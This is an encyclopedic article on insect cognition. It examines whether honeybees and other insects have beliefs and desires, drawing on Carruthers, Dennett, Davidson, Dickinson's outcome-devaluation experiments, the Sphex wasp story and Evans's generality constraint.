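# Insect Cognition and Whether Insects Have Beliefs and Desires

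## What would count as an insect having a belief or a desire

Insect cognition is the study of how insects take in information, store it and use it to decide what to do. Researchers usually study honeybees, ants, wasps and fruit flies. Naturalists began experimenting on them in the field in the nineteenth century, and biologists now also record from their nerve cells. The question of whether insects ever act on beliefs and desires is as much philosophical as biological. A person acts on both when she walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and believes there is one inside.

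A honeybee finds flowers 200 metres north of her hive, drinks, and flies home. The next morning she flies straight back to them. She cannot see the flowers from the hive entrance, so something inside her must explain why she flies north and not east. The everyday explanation is that she believes there is nectar to the north and wants some. A rival explanation, which predicts the same flight, is that the look of the hive entrance in morning light triggers a flight of a certain distance and direction, much as pressing a button rings a doorbell.

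### Belief, desire and content

A belief represents the world as being a certain way, and it is true if the world is that way and false if it isn't. A desire represents how things are to become, and events satisfy or frustrate it. Philosophers call what a belief or desire represents its content, for example that nectar lies 200 metres north of the hive. A person can picture something without believing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* gives the example of someone who looks down a railway track, shuts her eyes and vividly recalls the rails meeting in the distance, without believing that they meet.

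Beliefs can be false, so a believer can be mistaken. If a farmer mows the flowers overnight and the bee still flies north, the first explanation implies that she is acting on a false belief, while the second implies that she has made no mistake, just as a doorbell makes no mistake when a branch falls against the button.

Beliefs and desires explain behaviour only together. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, starts from the idea that an animal does what it thinks will produce what it wants. He points out that if we can attribute any belief and any desire to the animal, we can explain any behaviour. We could say that a monkey screamed because it wanted to eat an eagle and thought the noise would make the eagle drop dead. To limit the choice, Bennett ties beliefs to what the animal's senses can detect, and assumes that basic desires stay fairly steady except when the animal's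 condition changes, as when it has just eaten.

Bennett also has a rule for determining the content of a belief. Suppose an animal gives a certain cry whenever a black patch fills at least one per cent of a clear sky. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of response, so we can explain the cry without mentioning belief. But suppose the cry follows dozens of different sights, sounds and smells that have nothing in common except that each is evidence of a predator nearby. The simplest general account of the cries then has to include the proposition that a predator is nearby, and Bennett takes this as grounds for saying that the animal believes it. A sceptic can still argue that each stimulus is linked to the cry separately. This explanation becomes less plausible as the number of links grows, but an insect may need few enough for it to remain plausible.

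### Views that rule insects out from the start

The philosopher Donald Davidson held that only creatures with language have beliefs. When a dog chases a cat and barks up a tree, we could say that the dog believes the cat is in the tree, or that it believes the small furry thing is in the tallest object in the yard. Davidson thought that only speech could settle which description is right. He also thought that a belief about cats requires endlessly many other beliefs about cats, and that we have no good grounds for attributing those to an animal without language.

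Davidson's main argument is that having a belief requires having the concept of belief. Someone who believes there is a coin in her pocket will be surprised to find none, and he says that being surprised means realising that her belief was false. He argued that people can only understand that beliefs can be false by comparing their own with other people's, which requires language.

In *On Being Simple Minded*, the philosopher Carruthers answers the point about description by observing that Einstein may have had thoughts that nobody else can think or put into words, and that these would still be thoughts. We can describe an animal's belief from outside, as a belief about those termites that they are in that mound, without claiming to share its concepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his later reply about surprise, which is that an animal can be surprised without thinking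 about its own beliefs. It needs only a mechanism that detects a clash between two contents (coin in pocket, no coin in pocket) and triggers alertness and attention. This second reply matters more for insects, since a small nervous system could well contain such a mechanism.

John McDowell holds that a believer must live in what he calls a space of reasons, which means being able to appreciate that one thing is a good reason for believing or doing another. A bee would have to recognise that seeing mown stalks is a reason not to expect nectar, and it is hard to imagine what would show that she did. Carruthers replies that people happily ascribe beliefs to apes without caring whether apes can appreciate reasons. This seems right about how people ordinarily talk, but it helps less with insects, because people are unsure whether to ascribe beliefs to them.

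On John Searle's view, a creature can have beliefs and desires only if some of them are conscious. He thinks dogs plainly have thoughts, because their sense organs work much as ours do and because we cannot otherwise make sense of a dog that keeps barking up the tree when the cat is out of sight. His view excludes insects only if they have no subjective experience, which is a separate question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty. Searle requires an animal's brain processes to resemble ours in the right respects, but we cannot learn from behaviour which respects those are, and we cannot swap brains to find out. Any difficulty this poses for dogs is greater for bees.

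### The intentional stance

At the other extreme, Daniel Dennett holds that something has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with the beliefs and desires it ought to have. He calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. On his view, beliefs and desires are useful abstractions, like centres of gravity, and nothing inside the agent need correspond to them one by one. A bee easily qualifies as having beliefs and desires by this standard.

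The usual objection is that a thermostat qualifies too, since one can predict its behavior by supposing that it wants the room at twenty degrees and believes the room is colder. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson (1995) similarly complain that the way sunflowers turn and mimosa leaves fold invites talk of beliefs and desires, and that anyone who takes beliefs to be real inner states must say when such talk is inappropriate.

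Dennett can accept the thermostat as a limiting case, but he cannot use the intentional stance to choose between the two explanations of the bee's flight, because it fits both. Choosing between them requires finding out whether some of the bee's internal states carry information while others set goals, and whether the two combine according to their contents to select an action. A system that works this way has a belief-desire architecture. Carruthers requires something like this, with states that are real and distinct.

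### Association, habit and Dickinson's rats

Associative learning strengthens or weakens links between stimuli, responses and outcomes. A dog that hears a bell before each meal comes to salivate at the bell. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever presses it more often, and in the simplest account the food only strengthens a link between seeing the lever and pressing it. Such a link is a habit, and it contains no information about what pressing leads to. The bee's morning flight might also be a habit, if each load of nectar strengthened the link between leaving the hive and heading north.

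Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues found a way to distinguish habits from goal-directed actions. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. They then gave some rats an aversion to the first food and the others an aversion to the second, by injecting them with lithium chloride after they ate it to make them ill. When the rats were returned to the lever, those with an aversion to the first food pressed less than the others.

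No food arrived during this test, so the rats could not have been learning that pressing now produced something unpleasant. A habit alone would have kept both groups pressing equally, since both had been rewarded equally for pressing. The rats must have remembered what the lever produced, and their new dislike of it must have combined with that memory to reduce their pressing. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation.

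Later experiments gave conflicting results. Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that after a single bout of illness, rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar again in the meantime, as though they had to discover that they now disliked it. Robert Rescorla found a drop without a second tasting. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, partly reconciled these findings. They trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order, pulling a chain and then pressing a lever or the reverse, for a sugar solution. After illness, the rats immediately performed the second action less often, but they performed the first less often only if they had tasted the sugar again.

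So a negative result is weak evidence. Heyes and Dickinson point out that an experimenter who expects thirst to change a rat's appetite for sugar water, and sees no change, may wrongly conclude that the rat has no goals, when it has merely never drunk sugar water while thirsty. The same caution applies when a bee's behavior doesn't change after its reward is spoiled.

Dickinson's other test is whether an animal keeps track of what its actions cause. An experimenter trains a rat to press for food, then also gives it food regardless of what it does. As *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes, the rat then presses less, so it had kept track of whether pressing made a difference. According to Carruthers, rats and people are subject to the same illusion. If a signal accompanies the free rewards, both go on acting as if their own behaviour were producing the others.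 *Actions and Habits* (2018) calls the requirements of the two tests the desire criterion and the belief criterion, and treats behaviour that does not meet both as habit.

Behaviour that looks purposeful in natural conditions can fail when conditions change. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned to peck at a small visual signal for food. The experimenters then changed the rule so that any peck cancelled the food. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking, but this meant that food followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in forty trials. In the wild, where approaching signs of food usually leads to food, the same bird would look sensible. Heyes and Dickinson therefore doubt that good navigation alone could show that a bee's cognitive map (a store of places in one frame of reference) means anything to the bee. Evolution makes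 mindless behaviour look rational in natural conditions, so the informative cases are those in unnatural conditions.

Carruthers accepts the rat results but thinks the second demand is too strong. A bird flying to a seed it has hidden needs to know where the seed is, but it doesn't have to represent its own flying as the cause of getting there.

### The Sphex wasp

The best-known example of insect behaviour under unnatural conditions involves a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. She stings a cricket to paralyse it, drags it to the entrance of her burrow as food for her young, goes in as if to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is below, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to inspect again. In the familiar version, this happened forty times in a row. The engineer Dean Wooldridge told the story in 1963,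 Dennett quoted it repeatedly, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that passes for intelligence.

In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to its origin and found that the evidence had never supported it as told. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repeats in 1879, but when he tried a second colony of the same species, the wasps took the cricket straight in after two or three trials. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American wasp that did the same after four displacements on two days and after seven on another. Wooldridge apparently took the story from a popular science book that mentions the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph, but he left that result out. Keijzer lists Carruthers among the many who repeated the story.

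Later studies are mixed. In work published in 1985, Jane Brockmann ran the test systematically on 31 wasps, moving the prey to fifteen different places. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke out of the loop, and the rest gave up or did not finish for other reasons. Walter Teschner had pointed out in 1959 that some digger wasps go inside to turn round, so the extra visit helps them drag the prey in.

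Even an accurate record of the wasps' behaviour leaves open whether they have beliefs. People have beliefs even though they sneeze in a fixed pattern, so twelve wasps that behaved inflexibly prove little about what else wasps can do. Flexible behaviour would not prove that an insect has beliefs either. Some male crickets sing for mates while others wait silently near a singer and intercept the females, and a silent male may start singing once the singers are gone. Carruthers thinks an inherited programme with a conditional rule could produce this behaviour without the cricket believing anything.

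### The insect brain

Insects produce all this behaviour with very small brains. A fruit fly's brain contains roughly 140,000 neurons and a honeybee's a little under a million, compared with some 86 billion in a human brain. Ants are usually estimated to have around a quarter of a million, though the number varies considerably between species. Much of an insect's brain serves the senses, but two other structures matter most for the question of belief. The mushroom bodies, one on each side of the brain, contain small, densely packed neurons and are central to learning and memory. In honeybees they hold about a third of the brain's neurons. The central complex, which lies across the midline, tracks the insect's heading and helps it steer.

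### Five tests

The following working list of tests is this reference's own, drawn from several writers who do not all accept every item. The everyday examples concern a man who knows where the bakery is.

1. Detachment: the state guides action when the thing it is about is out of sight, hearing and smell. He sets off for the bakery from his kitchen, three streets away.
2. Shared use: the same stored information serves more than one goal. Knowing where the bakery is gets him bread on Monday, and on Tuesday it helps him find the friend who said she would wait outside it.
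3. Separate wants: a change in what he wants changes what he does, with no new learning about the world. After a large lunch he walks past the bakery, and he has not forgotten what it sells.
4. Recombination: parts of one content can join with parts of another. If he can think that the bakery is north of the station and that the bank is east of the park, he can also think that the bakery is east of the park.
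5. Error: the state can be false, and behaviour then follows the falsehood. The bakery closed last week, nobody told him, and he walks there with his shopping bag.

The shared-use test comes from Bennett, who looks for animals that put one piece of information to many uses, and the separate-wants test comes from Dickinson's devaluation experiments. The recombination test is Gareth Evans's generality constraint. Carruthers finds the constraint very plausible but denies that a creature must actually form every thought its concepts allow. Dennett does not require recombination, because he does not require inner parts that could recombine. Detachment is the easiest test for a simple device to pass. A heating timer, for example, turns on the heat at six in the morning because of a setting somebody made the night before. Heyes and Dickinson would also want evidence about causes, and Davidson would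 not call a creature a believer unless it could talk, even if it passed all five tests.

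## The argument that honeybees have beliefs and desires

In *On Being Simple Minded* (2004), Carruthers argues that honeybees have beliefs and desires in the same sense that people do, and that other navigating insects probably have them too. Bees would have far fewer than people, but he thinks a mind could work with only a few dozen types of desire and a few thousand types of belief. His argument depends on claims about how a brain must work to do what a bee does, and several of those claims are open to challenge.

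### What a mind needs

On Carruthers's account, beliefs and desires must be real, distinct from each other, and discrete, so that one belief and one desire can produce an action while the others play no part. They must also have parts that determine how they combine. In *Invertebrate Minds* (2007), Carruthers gives the example of deciding not to go out and water some new plants because it will rain here today. The decision comes from the belief about rain and not from, say, a wish to read a book. It would probably be different if the belief were that it will rain somewhere else, or here next week.

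He contrasts this with an animal in which perceptions and bodily states directly trigger stored programmes of movement. His example is an Australian digger wasp that builds a tower three times her body length over her burrow and tops it with a smooth bell that keeps out a smaller parasitic wasp. If the tower is buried while she is building it, she keeps building until it is high enough. If an experimenter buries the tower after she has started on the bell, she carries on with the bell, though it ends up half in the ground and useless. If someone drills a small hole in the tower's neck, she builds another tower and bell on top of the hole. A series of routines, each with a simple rule for when to stop, would explain all this without the wasp having any idea what the building is for. The *Sphex* wasp, another of his examples, is often less rigid than he assumed, but losing that example doesn't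 weaken his case for bees.

### The reply to Dickinson

Dickinson's standard threatens any argument from navigation, because a bee could find her way without representing what her actions cause. Carruthers replies that Dickinson wrongly assumes that behaviour must be innate or habitual if it doesn't come from causal reasoning. Animals also learn in ways other than strengthening links. In one experiment, rats explored a maze and found food in both a small dark room and a large white one. The next day the experimenters fed them in a different white room and gave them shocks in a different dark one. Back in the maze, the rats went straight to the white room. Nothing bad had happened to them in the maze's dark room, so they must have revised what they knew about it.

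Carruthers says that people find things much as his seed-hiding bird does. Someone who wants a beer sets off for the fridge without first thinking that walking will cause her to have one. The means she represents is a place, and he sees no reason why means must be causal rather than spatial. He also denies that real desires must be learned. Rats eat many kinds of food, so they must learn the value of each, but an animal with inborn preferences could still use a remembered location to satisfy them.

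This seems right, but Dickinson's tests also separate goal-directed actions from habits, and anyone who drops them needs another way to do that. Carruthers relies mainly on novelty. A bee that has just found a new flower patch may fly straight home by a route she has never flown, so she can't be repeating a rewarded movement out of habit. But an autopilot can also steer a course it has never steered, and few people would say it has beliefs.

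### The bee's abilities

Bees find their way partly by path integration, keeping a running sum of the directions and distances they have travelled. They take direction from the sun, correct for its movement with an internal clock, and judge distance by how fast the scenery flows past. They can also steer by landmarks and get a distance and direction from another bee's dance. Foragers are less likely to dance for weak sugar, for a distant site, or when a storm is coming.

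Carruthers concludes that bees have one set of systems that produces information about where things are, and another that produces goals from bodily states and circumstances. Any goal can in principle combine with any piece of information, and the result may be a flight the bee has never made.

Some of his evidence is weaker than the rest. He cites James Gould's claim that bees have maps, though he acknowledges that other researchers could not directly reproduce the experiments, and by 2007 he relied instead on Randolf Menzel's radar tracking. He also cites a report that bees ignore dances pointing to food in the middle of a lake, but researchers have since disputed that report. The main argument does not depend on either claim, because a bee that remembered only the distance and direction of several places from the hive could still combine those memories with what she wanted.

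### Separate modules and shared parts

The main alternative that Carruthers considers comes from robotics. In 1986 Rodney Brooks proposed a layered control system for mobile robots, called a subsumption architecture. Carruthers takes the equivalent in a bee to be a set of separate modules, each linking the senses to movement for one kind of behaviour. The bee would need at least five, for scouting, returning to the hive, deciding whether to dance, going back to known food, and following another bee's directions. Each would have to calculate distances and directions for itself. Carruthers calls this "wildly implausible", and he later added that brain tissue uses too much energy for such duplication to be likely.

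This is a good argument against modules that share nothing, but modules can share parts without passing everything through a central reasoner. Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, built an artificial neural network that navigates by path integration and a bank of independent landmark memories. A separate motivation network and mutual inhibition between the memories determine which memories are active. Le Moël, Stone and colleagues (2019), in *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation*, extended a model of one brain circuit so that it could store routes to food, take shortcuts between food sites and search around a feeder. Their extensions are hypothetical, though plausible given what biologists know about the neurons. Either design would avoid the waste that Carruthers describes, so saving brain tissue is not a reason to prefer his architecture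 to theirs.

Still, Cruse and Wehner's network keeps motivation separate from memory, which is part of what Carruthers asks for. The remaining disagreement is over how a motive activates the right memory. If a fixed connection links hunger to a particular memory, hunger activates that memory whatever its content. But if learning sets the connections according to what the insect found at each place, hunger activates the memory of a place because the insect found food there. It is then harder to say what a belief that there is food there would add.

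### One fact and two flights

Carruthers also has to show that the bee's information and goals combine according to their parts. He does this with two pieces of practical reasoning. When the bee is at the hive and wants nectar, the reasoning runs:

- Belief: nectar is 200 metres north of the hive.
- Belief: this place is the hive.
- Desire: nectar.
- Action: fly 200 metres north.

When she has filled up and wants to go home, it runs:

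- Belief: nectar is 200 metres north of the hive.
- Belief: this place is where the nectar is.
- Desire: the hive.
- Action: fly 200 metres south.

The bee has the same belief about nectar in both cases, and how she acts on it depends on where she is and what she wants. If bees reason this way, they pass the shared-use test.

In a footnote, Carruthers suggests a general rule for such reasoning. If the animal is at X, and the thing it wants lies a certain distance from X in a certain direction, it should travel that distance in that direction. The rule covers the outward flight. To apply it to the flight home, the bee needs an extra premise, that the hive is 200 metres south of the nectar, because her belief gives only the direction from the hive to the nectar.

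In the 2007 version, Carruthers adds a step in which the bee swaps the two places and adds 180 degrees to the direction. If nectar lies 30 degrees west of the sun, the way home is at 210 degrees. This is easy to compute, but the argument depends on it, because a bee that stored separate memories for going out and coming back would not be using a single fact for both goals.

A bee may not need any memory of the nectar to get home. Path integration keeps a running sum of her movements, which gives her the distance and direction back to the hive whether or not she has found food. She can get home by flying until the sum reaches zero. On this account she doesn't even need to reason about the hive, only to keep track of her starting point. Carruthers says that bees must be capable of something like his two inferences *if* the same item of information guides both the flight to the nectar and the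 flight home, but the ordinary return flight doesn't show that it does.

A better test is whether a bee can recall the way home when she recognises a place. In *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024) found that bumblebees foraging on foot could keep several vectors in long-term memory in parallel, and could recall them at a familiar location to head home. This supports the part of the homeward inference in which recognising a place calls up a direction. The bees did more than the circuit model in *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex*, which can store the position of a place but cannot retrieve it from a remembered view. The finding doesn't settle whether a bee reverses her outward memory or stores a second one for the return.

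### Does the bee know that it is nectar?

Even if a bee uses one memory to fly to nectar and back home, a sceptic can say that the memory is only a stored distance and direction that two routines use. A GPS unit can likewise use one saved position to guide a hiker to a summit or back. The memory need not represent nectar at all. Carruthers considers a similar objection about bees that follow dances. The dance indicates a location but not what is there, which the follower learns by tasting a sample of the dancer's load. Perhaps tasting nectar just switches on a routine for flying wherever the dance points.

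He answers that bees ignore dances for rich food that is too far away, and do not dance for it themselves, so they must combine what the food is with where it is. This shows that quality and distance both affect the decision. But a bee could weigh the two through an eagerness that rises with sugar content and a reluctance that rises with distance, without representing that there is nectar at that location.

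Carruthers later offered better evidence, from the work of the biologist Thomas Seeley. When a feeding site runs low towards evening, its foragers don't take up other sites the next morning. A few check the old site from time to time, while the rest wait on the dance floor and start foraging again when they meet a dance for it. Carruthers thinks that each waiting bee remembers that there *was* nectar at a certain place, and that the dance updates this to the present tense.

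The waiting bees do seem to compare a remembered site with a reported one, which a routine of flying where the dance points cannot explain. It is less clear whether they represent the past, since they might just assign a depleted site a lower value until new evidence raises it. They might also be recognising the smell or taste of their old flowers on the dancer rather than comparing locations.

A more direct experiment would use bees that know one site for nectar and another for pollen. It would test whether a nectar forager flies straight to the pollen site, without a dance to direct her, when the colony suddenly runs short of pollen. Carruthers suggests that a bee who finds her nectar site nearly empty might do this, but he doesn't cite an experiment that shows it. A positive result would be evidence of separate wants as well as shared use, because the colony's new need would lead the bee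 to use a different memory, based on the food she remembers at each site.

### Symbols, networks and plants

Calvo Garzón (2008), in *On the Cognitive Architecture of Insects and Other Information-Processing Systems*, objects to the requirement that beliefs be discrete and structured. He thinks it assumes that thoughts consist of symbols that stay the same in every thought where they appear. An artificial neural network can store everything it learns in a single set of connection strengths, so no part of it holds only one belief. Such networks can still recombine what they have learned. Jeffrey Elman trained one on sentences in which "boy" never appeared as an object. It still predicted "boy" as a possible completion of "the girl talks to", because "boy" had appeared in other positions where words such as "girl" and "man" also appeared.

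Calvo Garzón argues that if minds can work this way, Carruthers's reasoning would imply that plants have minds. The leaves of some plants turn during the night to face the coming sunrise, and they can keep doing this for up to four days without tracking the sun. The plant seems to have an internal state that stands in for the sun's position, as a bee does.

The leaves pass the detachment test, but there's no sign that the plant uses its estimate of sunrise for several purposes, or that different desires make it use the estimate differently. Carruthers requires beliefs to interact with desires, so he can exclude plants. Calvo Garzón's point about discreteness is harder to answer. We can't tell from a bee's flights alone whether her memory of a nectar site is a separate item or a pattern spread over the same connections as her other memories. The parallel memories that Patel and colleagues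 report are some evidence for separate items. Tetzlaff (2006) argues in *Bee-ing There* that bees' systematic navigation is itself a reason to think that their representations have language-like parts.

Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, accepts that bees compute with structured representations but denies that these amount to thoughts. Carruthers holds that bees use one navigation system inside the hive, relying on gravity and smell, and another outside, relying on the sun. Aguilera Dreyse says that a bee's two representations of the hive would then play such different roles that she would have no single concept of it. This standard may be too demanding, since the two systems do exchange information when a bee that follows a dance converts an angle relative to gravity in the dark hive into an angle relative to the sun outdoors. But they exchange a direction, which doesn't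 show that they share a concept of the hive. Evans's generality constraint also raises the question of how freely the parts of a bee's thoughts can recombine.

### What bees are owed

In 2007 Carruthers drew ethical conclusions from his account. He thinks pain matters morally because the sufferer wants it to stop. Some people on morphine say their pain feels the same but they no longer mind it, and he thinks we needn't feel sorry for them. If frustrated desire is what matters and bees have desires, it is possible to sympathise with bees. But he denies that anyone is obliged to. In his examples, a judge may be indifferent to the suffering of a murderer she sentences, and nobody could blame a man for feeling nothing as he watches his family's killer sink in quicksand.

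Carruthers concedes that the criminals in these examples are guilty and that bees are not. He answers that being an invertebrate might cancel the claim to sympathy. He doesn't derive this from anything more basic, and says it is a fixed point for him that insects make no direct moral claims on people. He still thinks that a boy who pulls the legs off ants for fun does wrong, because the boy believes he is making them suffer, and enjoying that will damage his character.

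He leaves moral philosophers with four claims that he thinks nobody can reconcile:

1. Human suffering calls for sympathy because it involves frustrated desire.
2. Invertebrates also have desires that can be frustrated.
3. Invertebrate suffering makes no direct moral claim on people.
4. The suffering of animals such as dogs, horses and apes does make such a claim.

Carruthers gives up the fourth claim, or keeps only a very weak version of it. He thinks utilitarians, who count every frustrated desire, will have trouble keeping the third, and he regards this as a problem for utilitarianism. Someone who is more certain that dogs matter than that ants don't could use the same list to argue that insects matter. Others could reject the second claim, since the evidence that bees have structured desires is weaker than Carruthers suggests.

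### Two kinds of desire

Carruthers has since given a different account of desire. Carruthers (2025) argues in *Decision-Making and Goals*, a chapter of his book *Explaining our Actions*, that the ordinary notion of desire covers two very different kinds of state. One of them involves valence, meaning how good or bad something counts as being for the animal. In *Pleasure and Desire*, a summary of part of the book, he says that to desire something is to represent it in a way that includes some degree of pleasure. For example, someone choosing a meal imagines a curry, and the pleasure this gives her becomes part of how she represents eating it.

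The other kind of state is a goal or intention. In *The Will*, Carruthers calls intentions "cold" because they contain no feeling, though they can cause feelings. For example, a student may keep to her goal of studying for a test even though a video game appeals to her more.

On this account, animals compare their options on a common scale of valence, and the comparison produces their goals. Carruthers adds in *Belief and Knowledge* that almost every animal studied represents how likely things are. An option's expected value combines the likelihood of its outcomes with their value.

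These summaries do not discuss bees. The closest link is in *On Valence* (2023), where Carruthers notes that researchers think valence is common to all organisms that learn what is good and bad for them, including many insects and even snails. The consequences for the 2004 argument are therefore inferred from his newer account.

Carruthers now says that desires represent how good something is for the animal, so they can be correct or incorrect, as beliefs can. On his view, only goals and intentions aim at changing the world to fit them. The desire for nectar in the outward inference would therefore have to be split into a valence, which is a graded feeling about nectar, and a goal. The way bees weigh sugar against distance fits valence well, and if valence is as widespread as Carruthers says, it is easier to credit bees with wanting things. But a graded feeling about nectar doesn't show that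 the bee also has a goal whose content matches her belief. An insect could have desires in his new sense and still lack the separate goal-setting states that a belief-desire architecture requires.

Evidence for stored goals in bees is harder to interpret. In Menzel's radar studies, researchers caught bees as they were leaving the hive and released them elsewhere. The bees first flew the course they had been about to fly. They may have been carrying out an intention in the wrong place, or just completing a movement that had already started. The possibility of stored goals also makes outcome devaluation harder to interpret. If a bee keeps visiting a site after an experimenter spoils the food there, she may be acting from habit, or she may have a cold goal that her new dislike has not yet overridden.

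Carruthers, in *Which actions?*, also stresses that much human behaviour does not come from reasoning with beliefs and desires. A professional tennis player starts his return before he is conscious of where the ball is going, and afterwards says that he decided where to hit it. A bee's hundredth trip to a familiar patch might be equally automatic, so new routes and sudden changes in need are better places to look for decisions.

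## Whether insect thoughts can be recombined

If a bee's belief that nectar lies 200 metres north of the hive has parts, as Carruthers claims, she should be able to reuse them in other beliefs, such as that pollen lies 200 metres north of the hive or that nectar lies 400 metres east of it. If she could have only the one belief, her internal state would work more like a switch, and "nectar", "north" and "200 metres" would be parts of our description, not of the state.

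### Evans's constraint and systematicity

In his 1982 book *The Varieties of Reference*, Gareth Evans argued that thoughts must be recombinable. Anyone who can think that a is F must also have the means to think that a is G, for every property G she has a conception of, and that b is F, for every other object b she can think about. So someone who can think that the soup is hot and that the bath is cold can also think that the soup is cold. His reason was that thinking that a is F uses two separate abilities, one for thinking of a and one for understanding what it is to be F. If she could only ever use them together, there would be no reason to count them as two. In a footnote, Evans exempted combinations that cross categories, such as the thought that the soup is a prime number.

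In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a related claim, called systematicity, that mental abilities come in groups. In the standard example, which Tetzlaff uses, anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". A tourist might learn only one of these sentences from a phrasebook, but then she would not understand the language. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained the grouping by supposing that people think in inner symbols that combine as words do, in what Fodor called a language of thought. Anyone who has the symbols for one of these thoughts has the symbols for the other.

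Evans held that a creature must be able to recombine concepts to have thoughts at all. Fodor and Pylyshyn treated systematicity as a fact about minds that a theory must explain, and minds can be more or less systematic. In a passage that Aguilera Dreyse quotes, Fodor left open the possibility that many animals' minds are systematic too.

### Strong and weak versions

Evans's requirement is strong because it covers every combination within the right categories. Carruthers (2009), in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, defends a much weaker one. If a creature can think that a is F, it need only be possible for it to think that a is G, for some other G, and that b is F, for some other b. Carruthers had applied the same rule to relations in 2007. A creature that can think that nectar is north of the hive must be able to think that some other things stand in that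 relation, and that nectar stands in some other relation to the hive.

In 2007 he wrote of other concepts that the creature possesses, and in 2009 of concepts that it could possess. Read literally, the 2009 wording includes a creature that cannot yet recombine anything, as long as it could acquire the concepts needed to do so, so the 2007 wording is the better test.

Even a weak recombination requirement rules out some states as concepts. Carruthers's digger wasp stops building her tower when it is three of her own body lengths high, so something in her registers the height. That measure is not a concept of three body lengths, because concepts are building blocks of thoughts, and a measure whose only role is to end one stage of construction has nothing to combine with.

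Carruthers attributes the much wider range of human thought to a separate ability, creative supposition. A child who pretends a banana is a telephone does not believe it is one, but she can reason about what would follow, so she pretends to dial and talk to Grandma. People can similarly suppose almost any combination of their concepts. Carruthers calls these states "faux-thoughts" because the thinker isn't committed to their truth, and he concludes that bees share the genuine kind of thinking with us. He also argues that only an animal that already had beliefs and plans could use suppositions, so believing must have evolved before supposing.

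This is a good reason not to demand the strong version of every believer, but it doesn't justify setting the requirement as low as Carruthers does, since there are many possible requirements between being able to form some combinations and being able to form all of them.

Elisabeth Camp's proposal, also from 2009, falls in this middle ground. She holds that a thinker must be able to entertain many of the combinations its abilities allow, and to do so when the things it is thinking about are not present. According to Quilty-Dunn's *Concepts and predication from perception to cognition* (2020), Camp wants to exclude creatures that are "passive reactors, at the mercy of their environments". An animal that represented food only when food was in front of it might form a new combination every minute, but only because the scene kept changing.

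### What a bee can combine

Carruthers, relying on Seeley's work, lists five kinds of thing that bees dance about: nectar, pollen, water, tree resin and possible nest sites. The dance itself indicates only a place, so bees use the same code for all five. If a bee knew three places and could combine each with any of the five things, she could form fifteen thoughts from eight parts.

The table sets out what such a bee might think and how good the evidence is that bees think it.

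| Combination | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One of the five things, located from the hive | Water is 300 metres west of the hive | Good: bees dance about all five |
| A different thing at a known place | There is now pollen where the nectar was | Weak: a bee might form a new memory and not revise the old one |
| The hive, located from a landmark | The hive is south of this tree | Good: displaced bees fly home from familiar landmarks |
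| Food, located from a landmark | The feeder is east of this tree | Fair: some displaced bees fly straight to the feeder |
| One food site, located from another | The pollen is south-east of the nectar | Open: a bee can make the flight without this thought |
| A dance that starts from somewhere other than home | A dancer in the hive shows the way from one patch to another | Apparently missing |

The evidence in the first row comes mostly from colonies, whereas Evans's constraint applies to a single thinker. Foragers often specialise, so a colony could cover every combination even if one bee located only water and another only resin. The best evidence that individuals recombine thoughts comes from swarms. Scouts looking for a nest site are usually experienced foragers, so a bee that located flowers in April may locate a hollow tree in May.

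A bee could work out the direct route between two food sites by adding two vectors. Suppose nectar lies 200 metres north of the hive and pollen 200 metres east, so that the pollen is about 283 metres south-east of the nectar. At the nectar site, path integration gives the bee a home vector of 200 metres south, and she may remember the pollen as 200 metres east of home. Adding the two gives her the direct route. The circuit model by Le Moël and colleagues takes shortcuts of this kind, but the result exists only as a steering signal while the simulated insect is travelling. It is doubtful that such a signal counts as a thought about how the two sites are related.

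These relations are a large share of the possible ones. If a bee knows the hive and three food sites, there are twelve possible relations of the form "x lies this way from y", and six of them leave out the hive. With ten food sites, 90 of the 110 relations leave it out. If bees can represent places only in relation to home, they lack most of the spatial thoughts that the strong version requires, though they could still make many of the same flights.

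Bees do well on part of Camp's second condition. A bee following a dance in the dark hive comes to represent a place that she cannot see and may never have visited. But Camp also requires the thinker to produce thoughts actively. The dance prompts the bee to represent that place, and the hive entrance or the smell of a familiar flower may prompt other memories. It is hard to think of an experiment that would show a bee thinking of the pollen site without an outside prompt.

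### Systematic navigation without sentences

Tetzlaff and Rey (2009), in *Systematicity and intentional realism in honeybee navigation*, use systematicity to address whether animals really have beliefs or it is merely convenient to describe them that way, a question that Dennett's intentional stance leaves open. If a bee's abilities come in groups because they share parts, then those parts are real. According to Arango Muñoz's review of *The Philosophy of Animal Minds*, Tetzlaff and Rey argue that only structured representations can explain how bees pass on and use information about time, distance and direction, and how they recognise places and recall the right directions from them. They conclude that bees have a language of thought.

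The honeybee dance is the clearest example of recombination. A follower that can read "200 metres, north" and "400 metres, east" can also read "200 metres, east", without separate training on each pair of distance and direction. It is harder to show that bees can swap the two places, as "John loves Mary" can be changed to "Mary loves John". Bees whose hive is north of the nectar could still represent the nectar as south of the hive, with the hive as the fixed point as usual. Swarm scouts come closest to a swap, because they locate a future hive.

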